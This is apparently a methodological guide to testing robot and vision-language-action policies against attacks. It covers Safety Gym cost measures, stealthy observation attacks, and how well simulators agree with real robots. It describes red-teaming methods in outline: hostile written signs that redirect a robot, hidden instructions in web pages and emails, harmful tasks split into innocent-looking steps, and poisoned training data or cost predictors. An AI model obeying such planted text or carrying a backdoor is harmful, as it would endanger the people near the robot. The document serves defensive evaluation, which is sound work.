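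Refusal is a poor measure of success here. If the robot stops working when it sees the sign, it keeps the mug out of the bin, but the visitor has still disabled it with a sheet of paper. The tester should count how often the mug ends up in the bin, at the coffee maker or in neither place. Only delivery to the coffee maker means that the robot both resisted the sign and did its job.

The tester also needs to include harmless text, because a household robot has to read labels such as "fragile" on a box and "caution: hot" on a pan. A robot that ignores all writing would pass a test made only of malicious signs but miss these warnings. A fair test might pair a sign that gives a harmful order with a label that contains useful information, much as RoboJailBench pairs its requests.

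Software agents face a similar problem. Li, Fung and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 agents were vulnerable to instructions hidden in data such as web pages and emails 24% to 47% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and text on a wall differs from text in an email, so these figures can't be applied to a current robot. The experiment does show that a user can lose control of an agent without asking for anything harmful.

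### From a refusal to physical safety

A refusal shows only that the model declined one request, in one wording, in one scene. Yeke and colleagues' results show that the refusal may not hold when the wording changes. A user may also be able to split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Similarly, Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a sequence of individually safe movements can be dangerous as a whole.

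Even a robot that refuses every harmful request can hurt someone while carrying out a harmless one. For example, the language model may agree to bring the robot's owner tea, and the arm may then swing the hot mug into a child. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, distinguish refusing commands from making safe plans. They tested 13 language models on 942 scenarios and found that the models often rejected clearly unsafe commands but struggled with less obvious risks. A safe plan doesn't guarantee safe motion, which depends on the controller, the speed and the people nearby.

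Failure to refuse a hazardous instruction is also weak evidence that an agent will carry it out. ReAct failed to refuse 90% of SafeAgentBench's explicit hazards but brought about the hazardous result in only 42%, by the simulator's test. For CoELA, the figures are 100% and 16%. Treating every accepted request as an injury would greatly exaggerate the current danger from both agents. But CoELA's incompetence can't be relied on for safety, because a better planner could remove it without making the agent any more likely to refuse.

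Testing at the planning level is still worthwhile. It is cheap, since RoboJailBench runs on an ordinary computer and queries commercial models over the internet. It can also cover harms that physics simulators represent badly, such as secret recording or discrimination. And it tests directly whether the robot's planner accepts a harmful instruction, which a failed grasp or a stuck lid could otherwise hide.

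Some checks are also fast enough to run during normal use. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025) describes a filter that classifies drone instructions as safe or harmful in 0.002 seconds, with an average accuracy of 94.58%. Harmful requests are probably rare, so most flagged requests could be harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter is wrong 5.42% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, it will flag about 54 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. A developer would have to decide whether the robot should refuse every flagged request or ask the user to confirm.

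Planning tests are hardest to justify when someone uses them to certify a robot. Li, Fung and colleagues found that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear, and a question about one picture is among the less realistic tests. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark released in October, also covers the safety of actions and plans. Measuring motion takes a different kind of test, such as Safety-CHORES, which records safety costs as a robot moves through simulated houses. Many VLAs also produce no written plan for a judge to read.

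I would not let a planner control an arm if it accepts many openly harmful requests. Even if it refuses them, I would run a more demanding test before letting it control one.

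## Measure broken safety constraints

Testers need to measure the harm a moving robot does as well as whether it finishes its task. Safety Gym records harm in a cost signal, separate from the task reward. A binary goal test ignores harm, and CARLA's driving score combines harm and task completion in a single number. The separation matters for security because some attacks make a robot far more dangerous without lowering its reward.

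### How Safety Gym counts harm

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Their tasks are to reach a series of goals, press whichever button is highlighted, or push a box to a target. A robot can incur a cost in five ways:

- entering a "hazard", a circle on the floor that marks a dangerous area
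- touching or moving a "vase", a small block that stands for a fragile object
- touching a fixed pillar
- pressing the wrong button
- touching a "gremlin", an object that moves around

In the standard tests, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot did anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps, so an episode's total cost is between 0 and 1,000.

This total measures time rather than damage. A robot that stands in a hazard circle for 100 steps has a cost of 100, while one that rams a gremlin and bounces off after one step has a cost of 1. Touching a vase while in a hazard circle adds a cost of 1 per step, not 2. The software also reports each kind of cost separately, and a tester should save those figures.

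The robot can hit some objects without penalty, such as the one vase in the easier constrained version of the goal task. An attack that makes the robot hit this vase would therefore score zero. Testers who know about this setting can change it.

### The constrained problem

Ray and colleagues define the training problem as follows:

choose π to maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

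Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, or the average over many episodes with different layouts. The developer chooses d, the highest acceptable average cost per episode. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, which allows a robot to do something unsafe in 2.5% of steps.

A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but its size is hard to choose. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average is below.

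Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, adding this method to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reduced the average cost above the limit by 97%, but it also reduced the reward by 76%. With the Doggo robot, the reward was about zero. A low cost can therefore mean that the robot hardly does its job, so a tester needs to report reward and cost together.

### When an average hides a disaster

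Suppose robot A has a cost of 10 in 99 episodes and 1,000 in one. Its average cost is (99 × 10 + 1,000) / 100 = 19.9, which is below the limit of 25, so it passes even though it spent an entire episode doing something unsafe. Robot B has a cost of 30 in every episode and fails. Ray and colleagues rank any robot that meets the limit above any robot that exceeds it, so A ranks above B.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
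|---|---|---|
| Average cost (limit 25) | 19.9 | 30 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 1% | 100% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 208 | 30 |
| Worst episode | 1,000 | 30 |

An owner might accept A's record if the bad episode happens by chance. But suppose it happens whenever a box stands in a certain corner. An attacker who can put the box there can cause the bad episode every time, which raises A's average cost to 1,000. To avoid attention, the attacker can do it only once in 100 episodes, which keeps the average below the limit.

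Ray and colleagues mention two stricter kinds of constraint. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a chosen amount. Conditional value at risk averages the cost of only the worst episodes, as in the third row of the table. Either could expose robot A, but only if the bad episode occurs during the test, so the tester should also search for the bad layout. Safety Gym makes this fairly easy because users can set the area where each kind of object may start.

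### Safety-Gymnasium and its upkeep

OpenAI has archived Safety Gym, which connects to its physics engine, MuJoCo, through software that has not been updated since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement that uses MuJoCo directly. The replacement adds two robots, speed limits, more realistic camera images and tasks in which several policies control parts of the same body. It also adds a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball, and records a safety violation whenever a finger joint leaves its safe range.

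Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce excessive shaking, so costs from the old and new versions are not directly comparable, even for a task with the same name.

Even without an attacker, policies trained to stay within the cost limit often exceed it. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, PPO with the Lagrangian method broke the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks. They report that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks, but costs differed widely between simulated bodies. The Lagrangian version of TRPO, another learning algorithm, averaged 0.98 times the limit across the six bodies but reached 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid.

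An algorithm's cost also depends on how it is implemented. On one button-pressing task, the FOCOPS algorithm had a cost of 1.21 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' code and 6.02 times the limit in the FOCOPS developers' original code. A tester should measure the cost of the exact policy on the exact task without an attack, since a published figure for the same algorithm could be several times too high or too low.

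It isn't clear whether anyone still maintains Safety-Gymnasium. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* lists version 1.2.0, from 2023, as the latest. In early 2025, RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* showed no code changes for nine months. The Peking University team, PKU-Alignment, still features the project on its GitHub page. Safety-Gymnasium remains the more practical choice of the two, but a tester should record the versions of the benchmark and MuJoCo.

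### An attack that raises the reward

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Liu, Guo and colleagues attacked policies trained to respect a cost limit. They used the environments in Bullet Safety Gym, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes as a variant of Safety Gym built on a different physics engine. The attack changes the policy's readings of the robot's state, each by at most 0.05 for a car and 0.025 for a drone or a four-legged "ant". It affects the robot's real position and speed only when the policy acts on the false readings.

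At every step, the attacker's software searches the permitted changes for the one that leads the policy to the action with the highest predicted reward. The best safe policy already has the highest reward possible within the cost limit, so an attack that raises its reward must push its cost over the limit. This proof applies only to the best safe policy, which a trained policy approximates.

In the Run tasks, the robot earns its reward by moving fast but incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it earns its reward by following a large circle but has to stay inside a smaller safe area. The table shows averages for policies with no special protection.

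| Task | Reward: clean, attacked | Cost: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 625 | 0.2, 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 359 | 0, 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 714 | 1.3, 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 296 | 1.3, 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 122 | 4.6, 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 232 | 4.5, 81 |

The attack raised the cost in every task. In Car-Run, the standard deviation of the attacked cost was below 1, so nearly every episode went wrong to a similar extent. The car's reward also rose by 11%, so an evaluation based on reward alone would have shown an improvement.

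Liu and colleagues call the attack stealthy because it can keep the reward high, which it did in only four of the six tasks. In the other two, the reward fell by a third (Car-Circle) and by 83% (Drone-Circle), and an owner would probably notice such drops.

They also tried an older attack, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible. It lowered the reward but often failed to raise the cost, perhaps because the disrupted robot stayed away from danger. A tester who uses an attack designed to reduce task success could conclude that a vulnerable robot is safe, so the search should target the harm in the threat model.

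Retraining the policies under attack greatly reduced the attacked cost. In Car-Run, it fell from 184 to almost zero, and the unattacked reward fell by about 10%. In Car-Circle, it fell from 89 to between 2 and 9, depending on the attack used in training, but the unattacked reward fell by about 40%. Training with random noise left the attacked cost in Car-Run at 184. The changes had the same maximum size in training and testing, so the results don't show how the retrained policies would perform under larger ones.

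This white-box attacker can alter every number at every step, which is much more control than someone aiming a laser at a distance sensor has. The results are therefore best read as a near-worst case for small errors in what the robot senses.

Later work suggests that attackers could target the safety cost itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that poisoned training data can make a model predict a low safety cost for a hazardous lane change. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs on costs that a video model predicts, so attackers could target the video model too. A tester should calculate the cost from the simulator's true state, because a robot's own estimate may be wrong in the same way as its actions.

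### Safety costs for vision-language-action models

SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, applies the constrained approach to VLAs. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a wheeled robot with an arm in AI2-THOR's simulated homes. The policy receives images from two cameras and a written instruction, then chooses among 20 actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists five kinds of safety-critical feature, including corners, blind spots, groups of fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

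Eight of these actions extend, retract, raise or lower the arm in large or small steps, so Safety-CHORES is better than ALFRED for testing whether an attack makes the arm knock something over while reaching for an object. But picking the object up is still a single command, as in ALFRED.

Training with a cost limit doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay within the limit later. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA's approach because nothing enforces the constraint while the robot is running, and proposes a separate layer to enforce it. Such a layer might stop a dangerous action even after an attack has fooled the policy. However, if the layer uses the same camera as the policy, one sticker might fool both, so a tester should attack them together.

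*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) extends safety testing to tabletop robot arms. Its software generates varied hazardous scenes and collision-free demonstrations for training, and its tests cover physical safety and whether the robot can identify what is unsafe. Tests of several kinds of VLA showed a clear gap between robust task performance and strict compliance with safety rules. More varied training data made the VLAs safer, but they still chose poor paths and misidentified what was safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), released the same month, also examines the gap between task success and safety.

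The LIBERO-Safety training data contains only safe demonstrations. This may be a weakness under attack, because a policy that has never seen a near-accident may not know how to get out of one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *LIBERO-Recover*, where they started policies from 2,178 situations in which a robot had already made a mistake, such as knocking a bowl out of place. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6% of ordinary LIBERO Spatial episodes, but in only 15.6% of those that began with a mistake. All six policies had a 0% success rate on LIBERO's 100 mixed tasks when the robot first had to clear away an obstruction it had caused.

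These failures happened without an attack, and the score counts finished tasks, not damage. Still, a brief attack could leave a robot in a similar state, so a tester should keep recording safety violations after the attack stops.

### What simple hazards leave out

Safety Gym's circles and blocks are good enough to test some narrow claims. For example, a circle can represent the area around an industrial press, and the cost then measures how long an attacked robot stays inside it. For attacks on sensors or motors, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) offers a similar tool that can repeat the same disturbance to measurements or control commands. This makes it easier to compare two policies fairly, although the tester still has to search for the most harmful disturbance.

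The original Safety Gym is poorly suited to testing attacks on object recognition. Its default distance sensor takes each object's position directly from the simulator and reports it on a separate channel for each kind of object. The policy never has to recognize a vase, so a sticker that disguises the vase would have no effect. Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks are more suitable, provided the policy uses only the images.

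The obstacles also move in simple ways. A gremlin doesn't chase the robot or wait for it to become distracted, as a person trying to cause a crash might. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully cover the constraints that matter when people and robots work together, and LIBERO-Safety says that simulation can't capture unpredictable human behaviour.

A cost of 1, like CARLA's collision penalties, doesn't show how badly anyone would be hurt. To estimate injuries, a tester also has to record speed and contact force, then check on hardware that the simulated forces are realistic.

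## Choose between simulated and real robot data

Most of the benchmarks described so far are simulated. A tester can instead use recordings of real robots or run new trials on a physical robot. Recordings are free to download and contain real camera images, but the robot in a recording can't react to an attack. A physical trial shows what the attacked robot does, but it is slow and may damage the robot.

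### Three sets of recordings

O'Neill and colleagues converted all 60 datasets in Open X-Embodiment to one file format, RLDS, which supports different numbers of cameras and kinds of action. To train their first models, they also picked one camera view from each dataset, resized the images and rescaled the actions. Because of the rescaling, an error of 0.1 in a predicted action might mean a few millimetres on one robot and several centimetres on another. A tester should convert errors back to physical units before comparing robots.

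The collection covers robots and skills unevenly. Franka arms appear in the most datasets and the widest variety of scenes, but the xArm and Google's robot account for the most runs because of a few large datasets. Most of the recorded skills involve picking something up and putting it down. An average over the whole collection is therefore a poor measure of performance on rare robots or skills. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that pooling data is also a supply-chain risk, since an attacker could plant demonstrations in one contributor's data.

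The first models trained on the pooled data showed that skills learned on one robot can transfer to another. On five small datasets, the 35-million-parameter RT-1-X had a mean success rate 50% higher than that of the models each laboratory had built for its own robot. It did worse where data was plentiful. On Google's robot, it scored 73%, compared with 92% for the same design trained only on that robot's recordings. The much larger RT-2-X scored 91%.

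O'Neill and colleagues then tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in the Bridge recordings of a small WidowX arm but not in the robot's own data. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, but only 42.8% when trained without the Bridge data. If useful skills can transfer between robots this way, planted behaviour might too. These experiments included no attack, but an evaluator who poisons one robot's data should also test the resulting policy on other robots.

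BridgeData V2 and DROID each cover one type of robot arm. BridgeData V2 uses the WidowX, which SimplerEnv simulates. DROID uses a standard set-up that several universities own. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Franka arm on a movable table, with one camera on the wrist and at least one beside the robot. Policies trained on DROID can work in new rooms without further training, so a tester can run the same policy in several laboratories.

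### What a recording cannot show

Once an attack changes an action, the next image in the recording no longer follows from what the robot did. Suppose an altered camera image shifts a robot's sideways movement by 1 millimetre at every step. An open-loop test over 30 steps reports an average error of 1 millimetre. On a moving robot, the gripper's displacement carries over:

displacement after a step = k × displacement before it + 1 mm

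The number k describes how the policy reacts when the gripper is in the wrong place. If the policy steers back towards the right path, k is below 1. If it doesn't react, k is 1, and if the unfamiliar view makes it steer further away, k is above 1. Suppose also that the gripper misses a mug's handle when it is more than 20 millimetres off.

| Reaction to the displacement | Open-loop error | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | Misses the handle? |
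|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of it (k = 0.8) | 1 mm | 4.5 mm | 5 mm | No |
| Ignores it (k = 1) | 1 mm | 10 mm | 30 mm | From step 21 |
| Adds a tenth to it (k = 1.1) | 1 mm | 16 mm | 164 mm | From step 12 |

All three policies have the same open-loop error, but only the first stays close enough to reach the handle. You can't determine k from the recording, because every image in it shows the gripper where the demonstrator put it.

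A large open-loop error, however, may be harmless. If a robot passes a box on the left when the demonstrator passed it on the right, its actions will differ from the recording for many steps, but it may still complete the task.

Recordings are still useful for a first check, because a tester without a robot can edit thousands of real camera images and see which edits change the policy's action.

### Simulators, recordings and physical robots

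The table compares the options for someone testing an attack.

| | Simulator | Recording | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nearly exact | Exact | Limited, because lighting, wear and object positions vary |
| Price per trial | Computing time | Computing time | Robot time, and a person to reset the scene |
| Ground truth | Position of every object, and every contact | Only what the laboratory recorded | Human scoring or extra sensors |
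| Contact physics | Approximate | Real, but only for the recorded actions | Real |
| Sensor realism | Computer-drawn images | Real images, though edits to them bypass the lens | Real |
| Danger | None | None | To people, objects and the robot |
| Freedom to insert an attack | Anything the simulator represents | Images, instructions and training data | Whatever the laboratory can do safely |

Jiang and colleagues found that two closed-loop simulator runs from the same start can differ slightly. Simulators are much faster than real robots, though. On one consumer graphics card, SimplerEnv runs about seven times as fast as a real trial, and a tester can add more cards more easily than more robots.

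### How SimplerEnv checks its agreement with real robots

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to rank policies in the same order as real trials do, even if the scores differ. Li, Hsu and colleagues replayed recorded actions on the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until it followed the real arm's path. They then pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm to match.

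To check the result, they ran the same policies on both and compared the success rates with two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Here Rᵢ and Sᵢ are policy i's real and simulated success rates, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and an r near 0 means no linear relationship.

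The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), depends on how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. If there are no such pairs, the value is 0. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, so lower is better.

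Suppose a tester has three policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Pearson r | | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are only 5 points apart on the real robot, so its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.03. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which are 45 points apart, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 for both simulators because it uses only the order of the policies.

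*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that Pearson's r is also unreliable when all the policies have similar real success rates, because small random differences can then change it a lot. That paper and *H2RBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, both report all three measures.

A simulator can do well on any of the three measures even if its scores are inaccurate. Simulator 1 has an excellent r even though it underestimates every policy by at least 10 points. A security claim such as "the attack succeeds in more than half of episodes" depends on the actual rate, so a high correlation isn't enough to support it.

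Li, Hsu and colleagues ranked six policies on three kinds of task with Google's robot. When SimplerEnv's images matched the real scene, the average r was 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. Ranking the policies by the error in their predicted actions on recorded runs gave an r of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. This is good evidence against judging a policy by this open-loop error, even without an attack.

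SimplerEnv also predicted some effects of natural variation. New patterned table surfaces lowered real success by 25% on average and simulated success by 24%, while new plain colours lowered them by 4% and 2%. A policy called Octo-Base scored 0% with the simulated arm's original colouring and 29.3% after the researchers recoloured the arm to look more like the real one. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X, as it had been in simulation.

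The original SimplerEnv is mostly limited to rigid objects and leaves out some shadows. It also needs a fixed camera, which rules out the wrist cameras that many current policies use.

### Scanned rooms and generated video

Two newer approaches fall between a hand-built simulator and a physical robot. In the first, researchers scan a real scene and turn it into a simulation. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two-to-five-minute video. Its software rebuilds the scene's appearance from many small coloured discs, a method called Gaussian splatting, and extracts solid shapes for a physics engine. This takes about half an hour on one graphics card, and the simulated wrist camera can move freely.

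PolaRiS had an average correlation of 0.9 with real trials across several scenes. Jain and colleagues also report that SimplerEnv no longer agrees well with real results for recent policies. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are proposing an alternative, but the missing wrist camera makes it plausible.

To improve the agreement, Jain and colleagues briefly train each policy on simulated demonstrations before testing it. These demonstrations don't have to come from the test scene, so this is reasonable when comparing skill. It could be a problem in a security test, because the extra training changes the target and might weaken a backdoor or make the policy less sensitive to a sticker. A tester should run the attack on the policy both before and after this training.

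Other teams are extending the method. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) adds deformable objects, and *SimFoundry* (2026) automates scene building.

The second approach replaces the physics engine with a model that generates video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model receives the current view from four cameras and the movements the policy has chosen, then generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, so the test is closed-loop even though no robot moves.

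The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths to the first image, and then built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across four kinds of change was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Predictions were less useful when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, because every policy did badly.

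Image editing also lets testers add hazards to a robot's scene without endangering anyone. The team generated scenes with objects such as knives or full glasses, paired them with ambiguous requests, and looked for unsafe behaviour in the resulting videos. They reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on the real robot. A few confirmed examples show that the method can find real problems, but they don't show how many it misses.

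Generated video has particular weaknesses for testing attacks. Each video lasts only eight seconds, so a slowly growing error may not have time to cause a failure. Veo compresses images before it predicts the next ones, which could erase a fine pixel pattern that would have kept fooling the policy. The model must also predict what happens when the gripper touches something. Jain and colleagues found that openly available video models do this unreliably, though they did not make that claim about Veo. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe.

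### RoboArena's comparisons on real robots

RoboArena runs physical tests at seven universities that use the DROID set-up. A central server picks two policies at random, and the evaluator doesn't know which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, states which one they preferred, and explains why.

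To turn these preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score:

chance that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If policy A's ability score is one point higher than policy B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. The scoring model also includes terms for each task's difficulty, because a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies provides little evidence of which is better.

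In RoboArena's first round, evaluators made 612 comparisons between pairs of policies drawn from a set of seven. After each comparison, they ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues then ranked the policies by average progress score and used this as the reference ranking. RoboArena's comparisons matched it better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The setup somewhat favored RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks as its comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. Still, seven laboratories cover far more rooms and objects than one usually can.

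RoboArena's scores also give simulators something to aim for. PolaRiS has a correlation of 0.98 with them.

RoboArena is less suitable for measuring the effect of an attack. Evaluators choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to vary only one thing, such as the presence of a sticker. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately submits false results. A tester can still borrow the paired design by running one policy twice from the same starting position, once with the attack sticker and once with a blank one. Whoever scores the runs should watch video from an angle that hides the sticker.

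### Agreement on clean rankings and agreement under attack

A simulator may rank policies perfectly when no one is attacking them and still mispredict which ones an attack will defeat. In this invented example, someone puts the same sticker in the real scene and the simulated one.

| Policy | No attack: real, simulated | With the sticker: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 80% | 20%, 75% |
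| B | 80%, 70% | 70%, 30% |
| C | 60%, 50% | 50%, 45% |

Without the sticker, r is 1 and MMRV is 0, the best possible values. With it, r is close to −1 and MMRV is 0.43. A company that relied on the simulator would choose A as the most resistant policy, even though A is the only one that the real sticker badly disrupts.

An attack that works in simulation may fail on a real robot, because attackers search for unusual images on which a policy fails, and some of those images may exist only in the simulator. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that navigation policies trained in simulation can exploit a simulator's imperfections, and software that searches for attacks could do the same. An attack may also work only on a real robot. For example, a shiny sticker may fool a real camera through glare that the simulator doesn't draw.

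Contact physics causes a similar problem. When Li, Hsu and colleagues changed the weight of a can and the friction of the gripper and drawers, success rates moved by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. That supports using the simulator to compare policies, but if an attack makes the gripper close slightly off-centre, whether the can falls could depend on the friction setting.

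The tests with patterned tables, gift paper and edited scenes are somewhat encouraging because they show that simulation can predict how sensitive a policy is to a visual change. But the researchers did not search for the most harmful changes, and the detailed SimplerEnv comparison of such changes covered only two policies.

A more direct check is to correlate the damage the attack does in simulation with the damage it does on the real robot. For each policy, the tester subtracts the attacked success rate from the clean one in both settings. In the example, success rates drop by 70, 10 and 10 points on the real robot and by 5, 40 and 5 points in simulation, a correlation of −0.5. This check requires some attacked trials on hardware, and its result applies only to the kind of attack tested. A simulator that correctly predicts the effect of a sticker may still be wrong about a nudge to the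 arm, because the first prediction depends mainly on the simulator's images and the second on its physics.

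## Check the score before adding an attack

Testers usually judge an attack by how far it lowers a policy's clean score, so a fault in that score can make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is. A policy may score well because it has memorised a few movements or because its training data is nearly identical to the test data. It may also lose points for failures that the simulator caused. Researchers have found all of these faults in popular manipulation benchmarks.

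### Policies that ignore their instructions

Suppose a tester rewrites LIBERO's instructions to confuse a policy, and the policy's success rate stays at 97%. The policy may have resisted the attack, or it may never have used the instructions.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second explanation. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm followed nearly the same path and still went for the bottle. It also grasped a can of alphabet soup they had put in the bottle's place. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air.

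Those examples come from a single task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates after deleting the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, did about as well without them on the Object suite and got much worse only on the Long suite. When the instructions named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies' success rates fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object.

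How much the instruction matters depends on the suite and the model. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

| Policy with a generic command | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 47.8% | 56.2% | 10.8% | 72.8% |

With the proper instructions, π0.5 averages about 97%. The ten Goal tasks all share a scene, so its 10.8% there is roughly what it would score by picking a task at random. In the other suites, the image seems to reveal much of what the task is. *LangForce* (2026) explains that a policy can learn during training to guess the task from the image, and then has little need for the instructions.

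If a wording attack fails against such a policy, the tester should report that the test was uninformative, not that the attack success rate was 0%. Someone might still redirect the robot by rearranging the table to look like another task, without changing the instruction.

A policy that tolerates a missing instruction may still fail when someone adds text. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added competing content to LIBERO's instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 2 of 600 episodes. AVA-VLA also dropped to nearly zero, while the other five policies kept at least 60% of their success rate on the original instructions. The cause could be how those two policies process the text, so a tester should try several kinds of change before concluding that a policy ignores language.

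Swapping instructions between tasks in the same scene is more informative than deleting them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a swap test for LIBERO. Each of the ten Goal tasks allows nine swaps, so running every swap from five starting states takes 450 episodes. Object tasks allow five swaps each. Spatial tasks allow none, because all ten have the same goal and passing the goal test wouldn't show which instruction the policy had followed.

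### The June 2026 audit

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues applied four checks to LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. They first checked whether a policy could score high without the abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure. To do this, they built a "probe" policy with about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. The probe has no language encoder and no pretraining on large robot datasets. Because LIBERO uses a fixed list of instructions, the probe can look up each task by number.

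| Benchmark | Probe | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: Spatial, Object, Goal, Long | 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8%, 92.4% | 99.8%, 100%, 99.5%, 98.8% |
| CALVIN: ABC→D | 3.24 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| SimplerEnv: WidowX | 0% | 97.9% |
| RoboCasa: original 2024 tasks | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| RoboTwin 2.0: randomised | 59.4% | 96.1% |

The LIBERO figures are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each suite, saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test. The last versions averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the reported ones. Even so, the probe shows that a policy can score well on LIBERO without understanding any of the instructions. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that other high-scoring policies lack that understanding.

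The probe receives no words, so wording attacks cannot affect it. A report of only its clean score and its resistance to these attacks would make it look like an excellent and very secure robot policy.

The second check found that only 19.8% of the improvements researchers had claimed on LIBERO were provably significant from the published averages, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but the averages alone are often not enough to tell. For example, under the audit's formula, a lead of one or two episodes on a 500-episode LIBERO suite test can never be significant. If the previous record was 95%, a lead of at least 11 episodes, or 2.2 percentage points, is certain to be significant. Whether a lead of 3 to 10 episodes is significant depends on which episodes each policy failed.

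A tester therefore has little reason to prefer the top-ranked LIBERO policy over one with a reproduced score, such as π0.5.

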